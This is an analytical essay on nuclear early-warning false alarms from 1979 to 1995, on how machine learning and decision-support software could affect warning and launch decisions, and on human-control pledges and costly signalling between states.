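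Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm every 1,000 days. On a quiet day, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 100,000, or one attack every 274 years. Over 100,000 such days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of attack. In a severe crisis, the prior might be 1 in 100, and the same alarm would mean about a 91% chance of attack.

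Better equipment only modestly raises the probability that a warning on a quiet day is real. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises it from 1% to about 9%, and detecting every real attack would hardly change it. The probability depends mainly on how likely an attack seemed before the warning, which a leader must judge from the other side's intentions rather than from sensors. Fear of surprise attack distorts that judgment. Two advisers could reasonably disagree about whether the same warning showed a real attack.

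A second sensor whose errors are unrelated to the first's helps much more. Suppose it has the same error rates.

| | Quiet day (prior 1 in 100,000) | Crisis day (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Same, with false alarms cut tenfold | 9% | 99% |
| A second sensor confirms the alarm | 91% | 99.99% |
| A second sensor sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The silo-based state, with its threshold of 67%, would launch on a single alarm in a crisis, and about one in 11 of these launches would be a mistake. If it checked a second sensor and that sensor detected nothing, it would not launch.

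The real false-alarm rate depends on what counts as an alarm. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine conferences among American command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held another 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers and begins measures to protect the forces. That is one every 137 days, about seven times the rate in the example. With the same quiet-day prior, the chance that such an event was an attack would be little more than 0.1%. No event led to the highest level of conference, which includes the president.

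### The alarms of 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered the live warning system at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and screens there showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software used in a test had crossed into the regular display and NORAD could not reproduce exactly how it happened.

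*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the alarm to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but working radars had detected none, and the satellites did not support the picture. Officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. No nuclear forces went on higher alert, but fighters had already taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

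In a more frightening account by Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by phone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive links this story to the November alarm, but Gates's account is second-hand, and three phone calls are hard to fit into the alarm's six minutes.

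The 1980 alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 28 May the error lasted six seconds and nobody acted. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command received warnings of two missiles, then 200, and within two minutes ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the Pentagon's screens later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific airborne command post took off, and the alert lasted 33 minutes.

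Hart and Goldwater found that three signs had revealed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the false signal came from the sensor itself. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a Soviet satellite. The sun, clouds and satellite were almost exactly in line, as can happen near the equinox. The system indicated one launch and eventually five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only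 five missiles. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, add that he noticed ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a rocket launched from Norway, but it was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile, and a single such missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. They worked out within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

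Accounts differ on how far the 1995 alarm went. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects versions ranging from a near-apocalypse to a routine event. President Boris Yeltsin said the rocket led him to use his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten.

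### Judgement and cross-checks

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would stop a false alarm from leading to anything irreversible, and Hart and Goldwater also credited the people in the system. Petrov's story is usually told to make the same point. The point is true but incomplete, because in the American cases the officers' judgement consisted mostly of comparing one source of information with another. Without radars and satellites that could contradict the display, they would have had much less basis for judging the warning.

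In an earlier American incident, a duty officer used both judgement and cross-checks to handle a false warning. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar detected what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom describes listening by phone as NORAD repeated "we have high confidence in the system". The rules called for bringing Brzezinski and Brown onto the line, but the duty officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was an old rocket body falling from orbit.

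Following the rules would have spread this alarm further, and the officer was right to depart from them. But he could do so only because he had a second radar to check. The incident also shows the risk of relying on confidence in sensor data. Another War on the Rocks article describes "medium or high confidence" in that data as the trigger for considering launch under attack, but a radar can be working perfectly and tracking a real object while the chance of an attack remains tiny.

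Procedures also made some alarms worse. On 3 June 1980, all the command posts already believed the data were wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, intending to end the incident. Calling it set off the preparations that put the Pacific command aircraft in the air. Hart and Goldwater defended sending bomber crews to their planes as a prudent and reversible precaution, but Soviet observers might not have seen it that way.

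Petrov had less to check the warning against, so his case is the best evidence for individual judgement. Chatham House notes that he knew the Soviet warning system was patchy, so in Bayes' rule he was assuming a high *f*. His reasoning about the five missiles was also sound if an American attack was sure to be massive, but it would have failed against a small strike intended to kill the leadership.

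Petrov probably prevented a more dangerous alert, but it's less clear that he prevented a war. If his superiors had believed the alarm, the likely next step was a preliminary command, which would have made the system ready to receive a launch order. Podvig says the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory. If that was also true in 1983, several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone launched.

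The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised the confidence that American officials drew from these episodes, pointing out that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious tension. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers were sceptical in November 1979 partly because relations were fairly calm. In the example, the probability that the same alarm was real rose from 1% on a quiet day to 91% in a crisis. Cross-checks seem to deserve more credit than the popular story gives them, but none of these American alarms tested the checks or the people when an attack seemed likely.

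### What machine learning could improve

Depp and Scharre argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, provided people still supply the judgement and context. Agahi similarly expects software to be better at detecting a launch than at working out whether it is a threat.

The most obvious use of machine learning here is sensor fusion, or combining readings from several sensors. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command had direct data from satellites and some radars as well as the false figures from NORAD, yet it alerted its crews twice. A program could have flagged the mismatch within seconds, but this didn't require machine learning. Afterwards, the military told the duty officer to compare the two sources before sending crews to their aircraft, and NORAD removed missile counts from the test message.

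Machine learning could help more with a false signal like the one in 1983. It might learn to distinguish reflected sunlight from rocket exhaust by small differences in how the brightness changes. It would need examples to learn from, but the rare reflection appeared in the first year that the Soviet Union used satellites in its command system. Forden and colleagues think the Soviet engineers solved the problem mainly by adding a satellite with a different viewing angle. They also note that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena, which would now be useful training data.

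Missile tests provide data on one launch, or a few, but developers would have to simulate a mass attack to train a warning program to detect one, and a real attack might look different from the simulations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, concludes that AI is riskiest in high-stakes uses with little real data and little human oversight. The false display in the November 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack, so a program trained on simulations might have rated it as very likely to be real if it had received no other data.

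Training can also build a hidden prior into the software. Suppose developers balance the training set by making half the examples attacks. Unless they correct for this, the program will treat an attack as 50% likely before it processes any data. With the error rates above, it would then report a 99.9% chance of attack after an alarm, when the right figure on a quiet day is 1%. An officer who saw only the percentage would have no way of knowing that the developers' choice of examples had in effect settled the political question of how likely an attack was.

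Depp and Scharre also argue that a program that recognises missiles being fuelled should report "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch", because the second is a conclusion that depends on the wider situation.

An opponent could also try to fool the software. The workshop report describes altering an input too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a program misclassify it, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training examples. An attacker might use these methods to hide a real launch, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing them. An intruder in the warning network could also cause such false alarms. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated errors might cause "a real alarm to be ignored", and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could handle a real attack that began with stray data.

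### When two sources become one

The worst effect of fusion could be the loss of independent evidence. American warning officers get this evidence by checking one type of sensor against another, a practice called dual phenomenology. In the table, confirmation from a second sensor raised the estimated probability of an attack on a quiet day from 1% to 91% because the two sensors' errors were independent.

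Now suppose one program processes both feeds and, one time in ten, a mistake about the first sensor's data spreads to the second sensor's. Confirmation then raises the chance of attack only to about 9%, even if the satellite and the radar both work as well as before. Officers who still treat the two readings as independent will think the chance is 91%.

Depp and Scharre suggest a "dual algorithm" approach, in which two AI systems use different methods and different training data. This should help against faults in either program. It is less likely to correct mistakes about what a mass attack looks like, because both development teams would probably rely on similar simulations. Officers also need to see the separate sensor readings. In 1980 the boards that showed the false numbers also showed that sensor signals were missing, so the officers suspected an error from the start. A single combined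 estimate would have hidden that contradiction.

### Whether leaders get more time

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Others feared that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions and speed up the conflict. The Arms Control Association predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement.

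Both sides could be right about different stages of a crisis. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how long the president has to decide. In the first section's example, if software cut the time for confirming the attack and convening the conference from five minutes to two, the president would have 23 minutes instead of 20 against a missile with a 30-minute flight. Against a missile from a nearby submarine, he would have three minutes instead of none.

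Software can't make radar evidence arrive sooner, though, because a missile must first come into a radar's view. According to Hart and Goldwater, radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. If an AI system gives a confident answer from the satellite data alone, leaders may act before the best evidence against it arrives. In October 1979, part of that evidence was that the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom assured Brzezinski that he and the president could have been on the line instantly, but with "only the uncertain data".

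Before any launch, the pace depends much more on what the two sides expect of each other. Suppose A's analysts once needed six hours to assess a movement of B's missiles and now need ten minutes. A's leaders could use the time saved to ask questions. But if B expects A to act within the hour, B may hurry to disperse its missiles, and A's software will detect that movement too. Neither side has to automate anything for this to happen. The workshop report also warns that states may assume the worst and believe that a rival has connected its warning system directly to its weapons.

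There is little public evidence about which effect is stronger. In their 2026 reassessment, Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations against Iran, while nuclear uses have had lower priority. They see "modest progress" on human control, mainly because of China's 2024 pledge. That pledge doesn't limit how fast software may analyse a warning or how quickly a leader must respond to it, so the optimistic case they made in 2024 still depends on design choices that governments have not disclosed.

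The workshop participants knew of no agreed American method for comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, including changes in doctrine. In the example, faster software gains the president three minutes, while giving up launch on warning could gain him hours if his submarines and his means of communicating with them would survive an attack.

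## What human control means when software advises

Several nuclear-armed states, including China in 2024, have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. Such a promise can mean that a launch needs a person's approval, or only that a person can stop it. Neither guarantees that the person understands enough to judge whether the launch is justified.

### One leader, six minutes

Suppose sensors report incoming missiles and a leader has six minutes to respond. Software has combined the sensor data and written a one-page summary, which puts the chance of a real attack at 90%. The software also chose the three options listed below it: strike the attacker's missile bases, strike all its military bases, or strike its cities as well.

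If the leader has to approve a launch, nothing happens until she picks an option. Specialists usually call this having a human "in the loop". If she has only a veto, which they call a human "on the loop", the software's preferred option goes ahead after six minutes unless she objects. The difference matters when she can't make up her mind or her aides can't reach her. Suppose this happens 20% of the time, and that the attack is not real. The chance of a mistaken launch also depends on how often she notices the error when she does decide:

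| | Launch needs her approval | Launch goes ahead unless she objects |
|---|---|---|
| She notices 10% of errors | 72% | 92% |
| She notices 50% of errors | 40% | 60% |
| She notices 90% of errors | 8% | 28% |

These figures are invented. In a false alarm, giving the leader only a veto is always 20 points worse than requiring her approval, though in a real attack it would make retaliation more certain. But her ability to notice an error matters more than which rule applies. A leader who has to approve but rarely spots mistakes is much more dangerous than one who has only a veto and usually spots them.

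Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a fully automated chain from sensors to recommendation technically keeps a human in the loop. But the leader's only information comes from the software. To judge its advice, she would need at least one source that does not pass through it, such as an officer looking at the raw radar data. It would help to know when the software has been wrong before. She would also have to consider options it did not list, such as waiting.

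Diplomats have discussed human control of conventional autonomous weapons for longer. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) summarise a 2024 UN report on what states think a human operator needs. The list includes enough information about the weapon's capabilities and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement, restrict targets, change the mission and switch the system off. The leader in the example can stop the process, but she has little else on this list.

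Human advisers also decide what a leader sees. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that US presidents already have a binder of reference material, known as the Black Book, for urgent nuclear decisions. He imagines replacing it in steps. A tablet could show the same pages, then link them to databases. Later, software could predict what the president wanted to know but didn't know how to ask. Finally, it could recommend courses of action, with the pros and cons of each. Long thinks each step might be reasonable but would probably add risk.

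The guessing step seems the most important, because until then the president chooses the questions. Human advisers can also contradict one another in front of her, but if they have all read the same software's summary, they may agree only because of it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz cites 1999 work by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The leader in the example could make both mistakes, by overlooking the option to wait and by trusting the summary over a radar that shows nothing.

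Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples, and few have had a military setting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten images in which some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured. After most answers, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

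People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI. These are the statistical model's estimates:

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (coding or using it) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
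| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. The results in the right-hand column are less certain than the others because very few respondents had a strong background in AI, and only 25 got both quiz questions fully right.

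Changing an answer can be the right choice, since the suggestion might be correct. For participants who had done badly in practice, the study compared how often the AI led them to correct a wrong answer with how often it led them to abandon a right one. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of these changes were corrections, so the advice did roughly as much harm as good. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the most background, which suggests that experience helps people tell good advice from bad. The study also found that people defer to humans as well as machines, and that they followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the source was supposedly well tested.

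Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is a job for a junior operator, and nobody in the survey risked starting a war. A smaller experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, put people in a position closer to that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 alarm false. It gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned what North Korea had done.

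In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable throughout, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI. In the third group, whose AI had earlier rated a low-risk crisis as very dangerous, only 9.1% launched.

The sample was small. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44, so the result depends on about eight extra people launching. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so the experiment can't show that people deferred to the AI because it was a machine.

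Trusting a system that has been right four times out of four is not foolish, but four successes prove little. A system that is wrong one time in five still has a 41% chance of being right four times in a row. Warning officers might see years of good performance in peacetime and still learn little about how the software behaves in a crisis.

The most useful finding may be that a single failure during training brought the launch rate back to roughly that of people without AI. Such a failure would be easy to include in military exercises. But participants had seen the failure only minutes earlier, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

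### Too much trust and too little

People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn found signs of this among people with the least background in AI, and note earlier research suggesting that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Horowitz describes a survey in which soldiers who call in air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

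Ignoring accurate software could be as dangerous as trusting faulty software. Suppose officers working alone recognise 80 of every 100 false alarms, and software recognises 95. If the officers ignore the software, 15 more of every 100 false alarms reach the leader as possible attacks. Officers would still be right to ignore the software if it were poor at recognising real attacks.

Both errors appear in Horowitz's cycle, in which people trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves, which he calls calibration. He calls the second stage a "trust gap" because people still judge the technology by its early failures while it keeps improving. He bases the cycle partly on the Gartner hype cycle, a model used in business to describe how expectations rise and fall, and admits that some technologies don't follow it. An accident could also make a military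 abandon AI instead of learning to use it well.

This is consistent with his study with Kahn if the officials who adopt a technology early mostly know a little about it. In that study, the people with the least exposure to AI trusted it less than those who knew a little.

Trust in software will probably be hardest to calibrate in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they see the weather the next day. Warning officers can learn how software handles false alarms and missile tests, but not how it handles a nuclear attack. Developers also keep replacing their models, so an officer may have learned how a version performs that is no longer in use. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. This seems right when the software reports an attack, but if it reports that an alarm is false, extra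 distrust makes a mistaken launch more likely.

### Weighing the tasks one by one

Lin thinks it makes little sense to be for or against AI in nuclear operations as a whole. Some uses, such as autocomplete in a word processor, are harmless, and letting software decide to launch would be absurd. For the many uses in between, he offers six conditions that each make a use less risky. The table applies them to three tasks similar to ones Lin discusses, but most of the ratings are illustrative.

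| Condition | Predicting when missile parts will fail | Planning cruise-missile routes in peacetime | Offering a leader three options in six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes would do little harm | Yes | Partly | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| There is a correct answer to check it against | Yes | Mostly | No |
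| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Something else can limit the worst failures | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

Lin says that the conditions have no common scale and recommends asking how many of them hold, but a simple count could mislead. Long imagines a program that reassigns targets in real time if a missile fails at launch. The program has a clear measure of success, resembles commercial scheduling software, and could probably be switched off without disabling the missiles. It might pass half of Lin's tests, but Long puts it at the risky end of the spectrum. It would be safer to rule out any use in which a mistake could be catastrophic and nothing else could limit the damage, however well it does on the other tests.

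Lin points out that the risk also depends on which weapons a state has, since an error in warning software is less dangerous if the state has no silo-based missiles to launch on warning.

Specialists who apply this kind of reasoning can still disagree about the risk of false alarms. Long thinks the risk from AI is modest compared with the risk from the partly automated warning system the United States already has. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the test data of November 1979 for a real attack. Lin's claim seems too strong, because working radars and satellites contradicted the test data.

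Lin also sees ways for AI to strengthen human control. The US military continuously screens nuclear weapons personnel for problems such as debt, addiction and security violations. Software could flag cases for a person to review, or help confirm people's identities by how they walk.

The most ambitious recent case for decision support comes from Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, rejects giving AI authority over launches or targets. But he wants the Pentagon to use it to predict how an adversary would react. In his example, American planners are considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. A model of China's leaders and forces might give these chances for China's response:

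- 68% for large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- 20% for no response
- 10% for a nuclear attack on the base in Guam
- 2% for a nuclear attack on Hawaii

Commanders would treat AI predictions as one input among several. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use" it.

It would be very hard to find out whether AI can do this. The figures imply a 12% chance of a nuclear response. If that were correct, eight such attacks by the United States would still have a 36% chance of drawing no nuclear response, so even eight wars would hardly test the forecast. Judging an adversary's intentions is also the kind of task that Lin considers least suitable for AI, because there is no clear correct answer to check against.

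In Peters's favour, planners have to guess at China's response anyway, and a general's judgement that nuclear retaliation is "unlikely" is no easier to test than a model's estimate. A model could help planners find reactions they had overlooked if they used it months before a crisis. But during a crisis, a leader might mistake an estimate of 12% for a measurement.

### Whether the danger lies upstream

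*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a launch, because opponents could manipulate its inputs and there are no data on fighting a nuclear war for it to learn from. Above all, political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision of their lives. Democratic leaders would face a public outcry if they did, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone can order a launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

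On this view, the real dangers arise before anyone considers a launch. AI could intensify arms races and mislead leaders about what is happening. It could also guide weapons that evade sensors and leave leaders only minutes to respond. The commentary recommends limiting such weapons, particularly hypersonic missiles, instead of pursuing symbolic bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

This argument is persuasive about most governments most of the time, but some leaders may worry more about dying before they can retaliate than about keeping the decision to themselves. Long suggests that a leader who trusts neither his officers nor any successor might want an AI that imitates his own judgement. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, its backup system for ordering a launch, in similar political circumstances. The argument also relies on the Chinese requests, which are weak evidence because a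 military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

The commentary also claims that leaders would not blindly follow AI advice that went against their own judgement. This is probably true, but automation bias can affect the judgement itself. In the six-minute example, the leader has no earlier opinion for the software's advice to contradict.

The United States already uses AI in the work that precedes a decision. Peters quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to humans. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander's successor, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast streams of data.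 Kimball fears that this use of AI will weaken effective human control. Neither commander's statement makes clear whether the software shapes anything a president would see.

### What governments have promised

The main pledges differ in how much of this earlier work they cover:

| Date | Source | What the pledge covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times |
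| July 2022 | France, the UK and the US, in a paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

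AI Frontiers reports that Congress, in section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, called for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

The most important difference is the word "informing", which appears only in the promise that France, Britain and the United States made in 2022. The six-minute example would satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, because the leader makes the decision. It might break the 2022 promise, because no person took part in combining the sensor data or writing the summary, although an operator watching the software run might count as human involvement. Lin notes that the scope of "the loop" is unclear and may not include assessing warnings or recommending targets.

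None of these texts bans AI from nuclear command. Horowitz says the four states have said they will not integrate AI into key decision-making about nuclear weapons, but this goes further than their wording. The states promised that people would stay in control, which still allows extensive use of software.

An attempt to spread the pledge failed in 2023, when the United States sought support for a political declaration on military AI. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons after officials from non-nuclear states objected. The officials worried that stressing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. About 60 countries have endorsed the declaration without that sentence.

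Whether Russia has made a similar promise depends on what counts as one. Horowitz does not include Russia among the states that have made one. Su and colleagues list it with India, Israel and North Korea as having no clear official position, but also quote General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces. He told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not fully understood. He added that such powerful weapons needed constant human attention.

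Karakaev's statement is evidence that Russia's commanders see the danger, but it isn't a promise. He made it in an interview, and the word "currently" allows for a later change. In UN discussions of conventional autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected the concept of "meaningful" human control. Pakistan is another unclear case, because it signed a "Blueprint for Action" from an international summit on military AI. If interviews and summit documents count, there are more states than the four on Horowitz's list.

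### Checking a promise about secret software

Lin considers limits on military AI fundamentally unverifiable. Satellites can photograph silos under construction and observe missile tests, but they can't see what a computer is doing. An inspector would need to examine the code that was actually running, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. With machine learning, even complete access to the program might not be enough, because its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers that people can't interpret.

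Inspection would also expose the system's weaknesses, as it would with a doomsday machine. An opponent with a copy of the warning software could test disguised launches on it until one went unnoticed.

Verifying human control matters least for the launch decision, because leaders already have good reasons to keep that decision for themselves. They have much less reason to keep people involved in analysing data, where software saves time and labour. But even an inspector who read every line of code wouldn't know whether a leader understood the advice she received.

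Exercises could provide better evidence. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable of February 2026 wanted to test people and software as a team, not just the software. A military could plant errors in the software's summaries and count how often its officers caught them. A team would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of such errors. Warning officers could complete that many tests over a year or two, but a president would not. The tests would mainly reassure the state that ran them, since a rival would suspect it of publishing only the good results.

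Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, argues that security agreements need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists had set out some national measures in March:

- defining narrow roles for decision-support tools and keeping records that show who was responsible for what
- avoiding designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis
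- requiring a new review before software introduced for one job moves to a more sensitive one
- setting up channels through which the military and AI developers can report incidents

The rule about new reviews may be the most valuable because, in Long's sequence, a reference book becomes an adviser through small changes, each of which could seem too minor to need approval.

Horowitz proposes that states make an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about such systems, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. He also suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, which the statement by Biden and Xi does not cover. Neither proposal would require states to hand over code, but each state would have to take its rival's word for what people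 were doing inside the rival's command posts.

Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear states discuss which features of AI they find destabilising, and that a UN body study the risks. They also see an opportunity to address launch on warning, where reliance on AI could be especially dangerous. A limit on how quickly missiles can launch would be easier to check than a limit on software. If two states agreed to store some warheads apart from their missiles, for example, inspectors could confirm this without seeing any code. But a state that depends on silo-based missiles would give up its main protection against a first strike.

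## Signals sent and read by machines

A government that promises to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons is speaking partly to its rivals, who cannot check the promise. Much of what states tell each other in a crisis is similarly hard to trust, because a state that wants to get its way has reason to exaggerate how far it would go.

A signal is a statement or action, such as a public warning or a missile test, by which a state tries to show an opponent its intentions or resolve. An indicator is something the opponent notices that the state didn't mean to reveal. Extra trucks outside a warhead store are a signal if the commander wanted satellites to see them, and an indicator if he hoped they wouldn't. In a 1970 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that observers trust evidence they think the other side can't fake, which gives the other side a reason to learn to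 fake it.

Jervis later studied why leaders misread each other. They tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe and to see an opponent's behaviour as more centrally planned than it is. They also assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious, so they mistake an opponent's fear for hostility. During a crisis, people who already expect an attack can easily mistake a routine naval exercise for part of a plan.

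### The price of being believed

A bluffer can make the same threats as a state that means them, so words alone are often weak evidence of intent. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader sinks costs by spending resources up front that he can't recover, as when he mobilises troops. He ties his hands by creating costs that he will bear only if he backs down, usually the audience costs of retreating from a public threat.

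Suppose winning a dispute is worth 50 to a resolved state and 20 to a bluffer, and the opponent gives way if the signal convinces it. Whether a sunk cost is convincing depends on its size:

| Cost of the signal | Resolved state | Bluffer | What the opponent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Would lose 10, so doesn't send it | Would lose 40, so doesn't send it | Nothing |
| 30 | Gains 20, so sends it | Would lose 10, so doesn't send it | Any state that sends it is resolved |
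| 10 | Gains 40, so sends it | Gains 10, so sends it | Nothing |

The signal distinguishes a resolved state from a bluffer only if the sender gives up more than 20, the value of winning to the bluffer, but less than 50, its value to the resolved state.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because a resolved state that ties its hands loses nothing if the opponent gives way. But they also run a greater risk of war, since a leader who has tied his hands cannot easily retreat. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon was puzzled that real leaders sometimes do.

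Part of the answer may be that real signals mix the two kinds. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, but that mobilisation also improves its chances if war comes. This makes backing down less attractive, though bluffing is still possible in his model.

### Signals without crews

A state that sends crewed aircraft towards a disputed border risks its pilots' lives. If it sends drones instead, the cost of the signal in the example might fall from 30 to 10, which is low enough that a bluffing state could send it too. An opponent that had thought there was a 40% chance that the state was resolved would have no reason to change that estimate after seeing the drones.

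The opponent might respond by giving way only half the time. A bluffer would then gain 10 on average, just enough to cover the cost, so some bluffers would not send drones, and sending them would convey a little information after all. But the opponent would also stand firm half the time against states that really were prepared to fight. Cheap signals could therefore lead to more wars even if everyone understands how cheap they are.

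Experiments give this worry some support. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) found that most kinds of low-cost signal were no more credible than a free one, while high-cost signals were much more credible. The exception was the low-cost signal whose cost the sender could recover by carrying out the threat. Ammunition shipped to the front might be an example, since it is wasted if the state backs down but useful if it fights.

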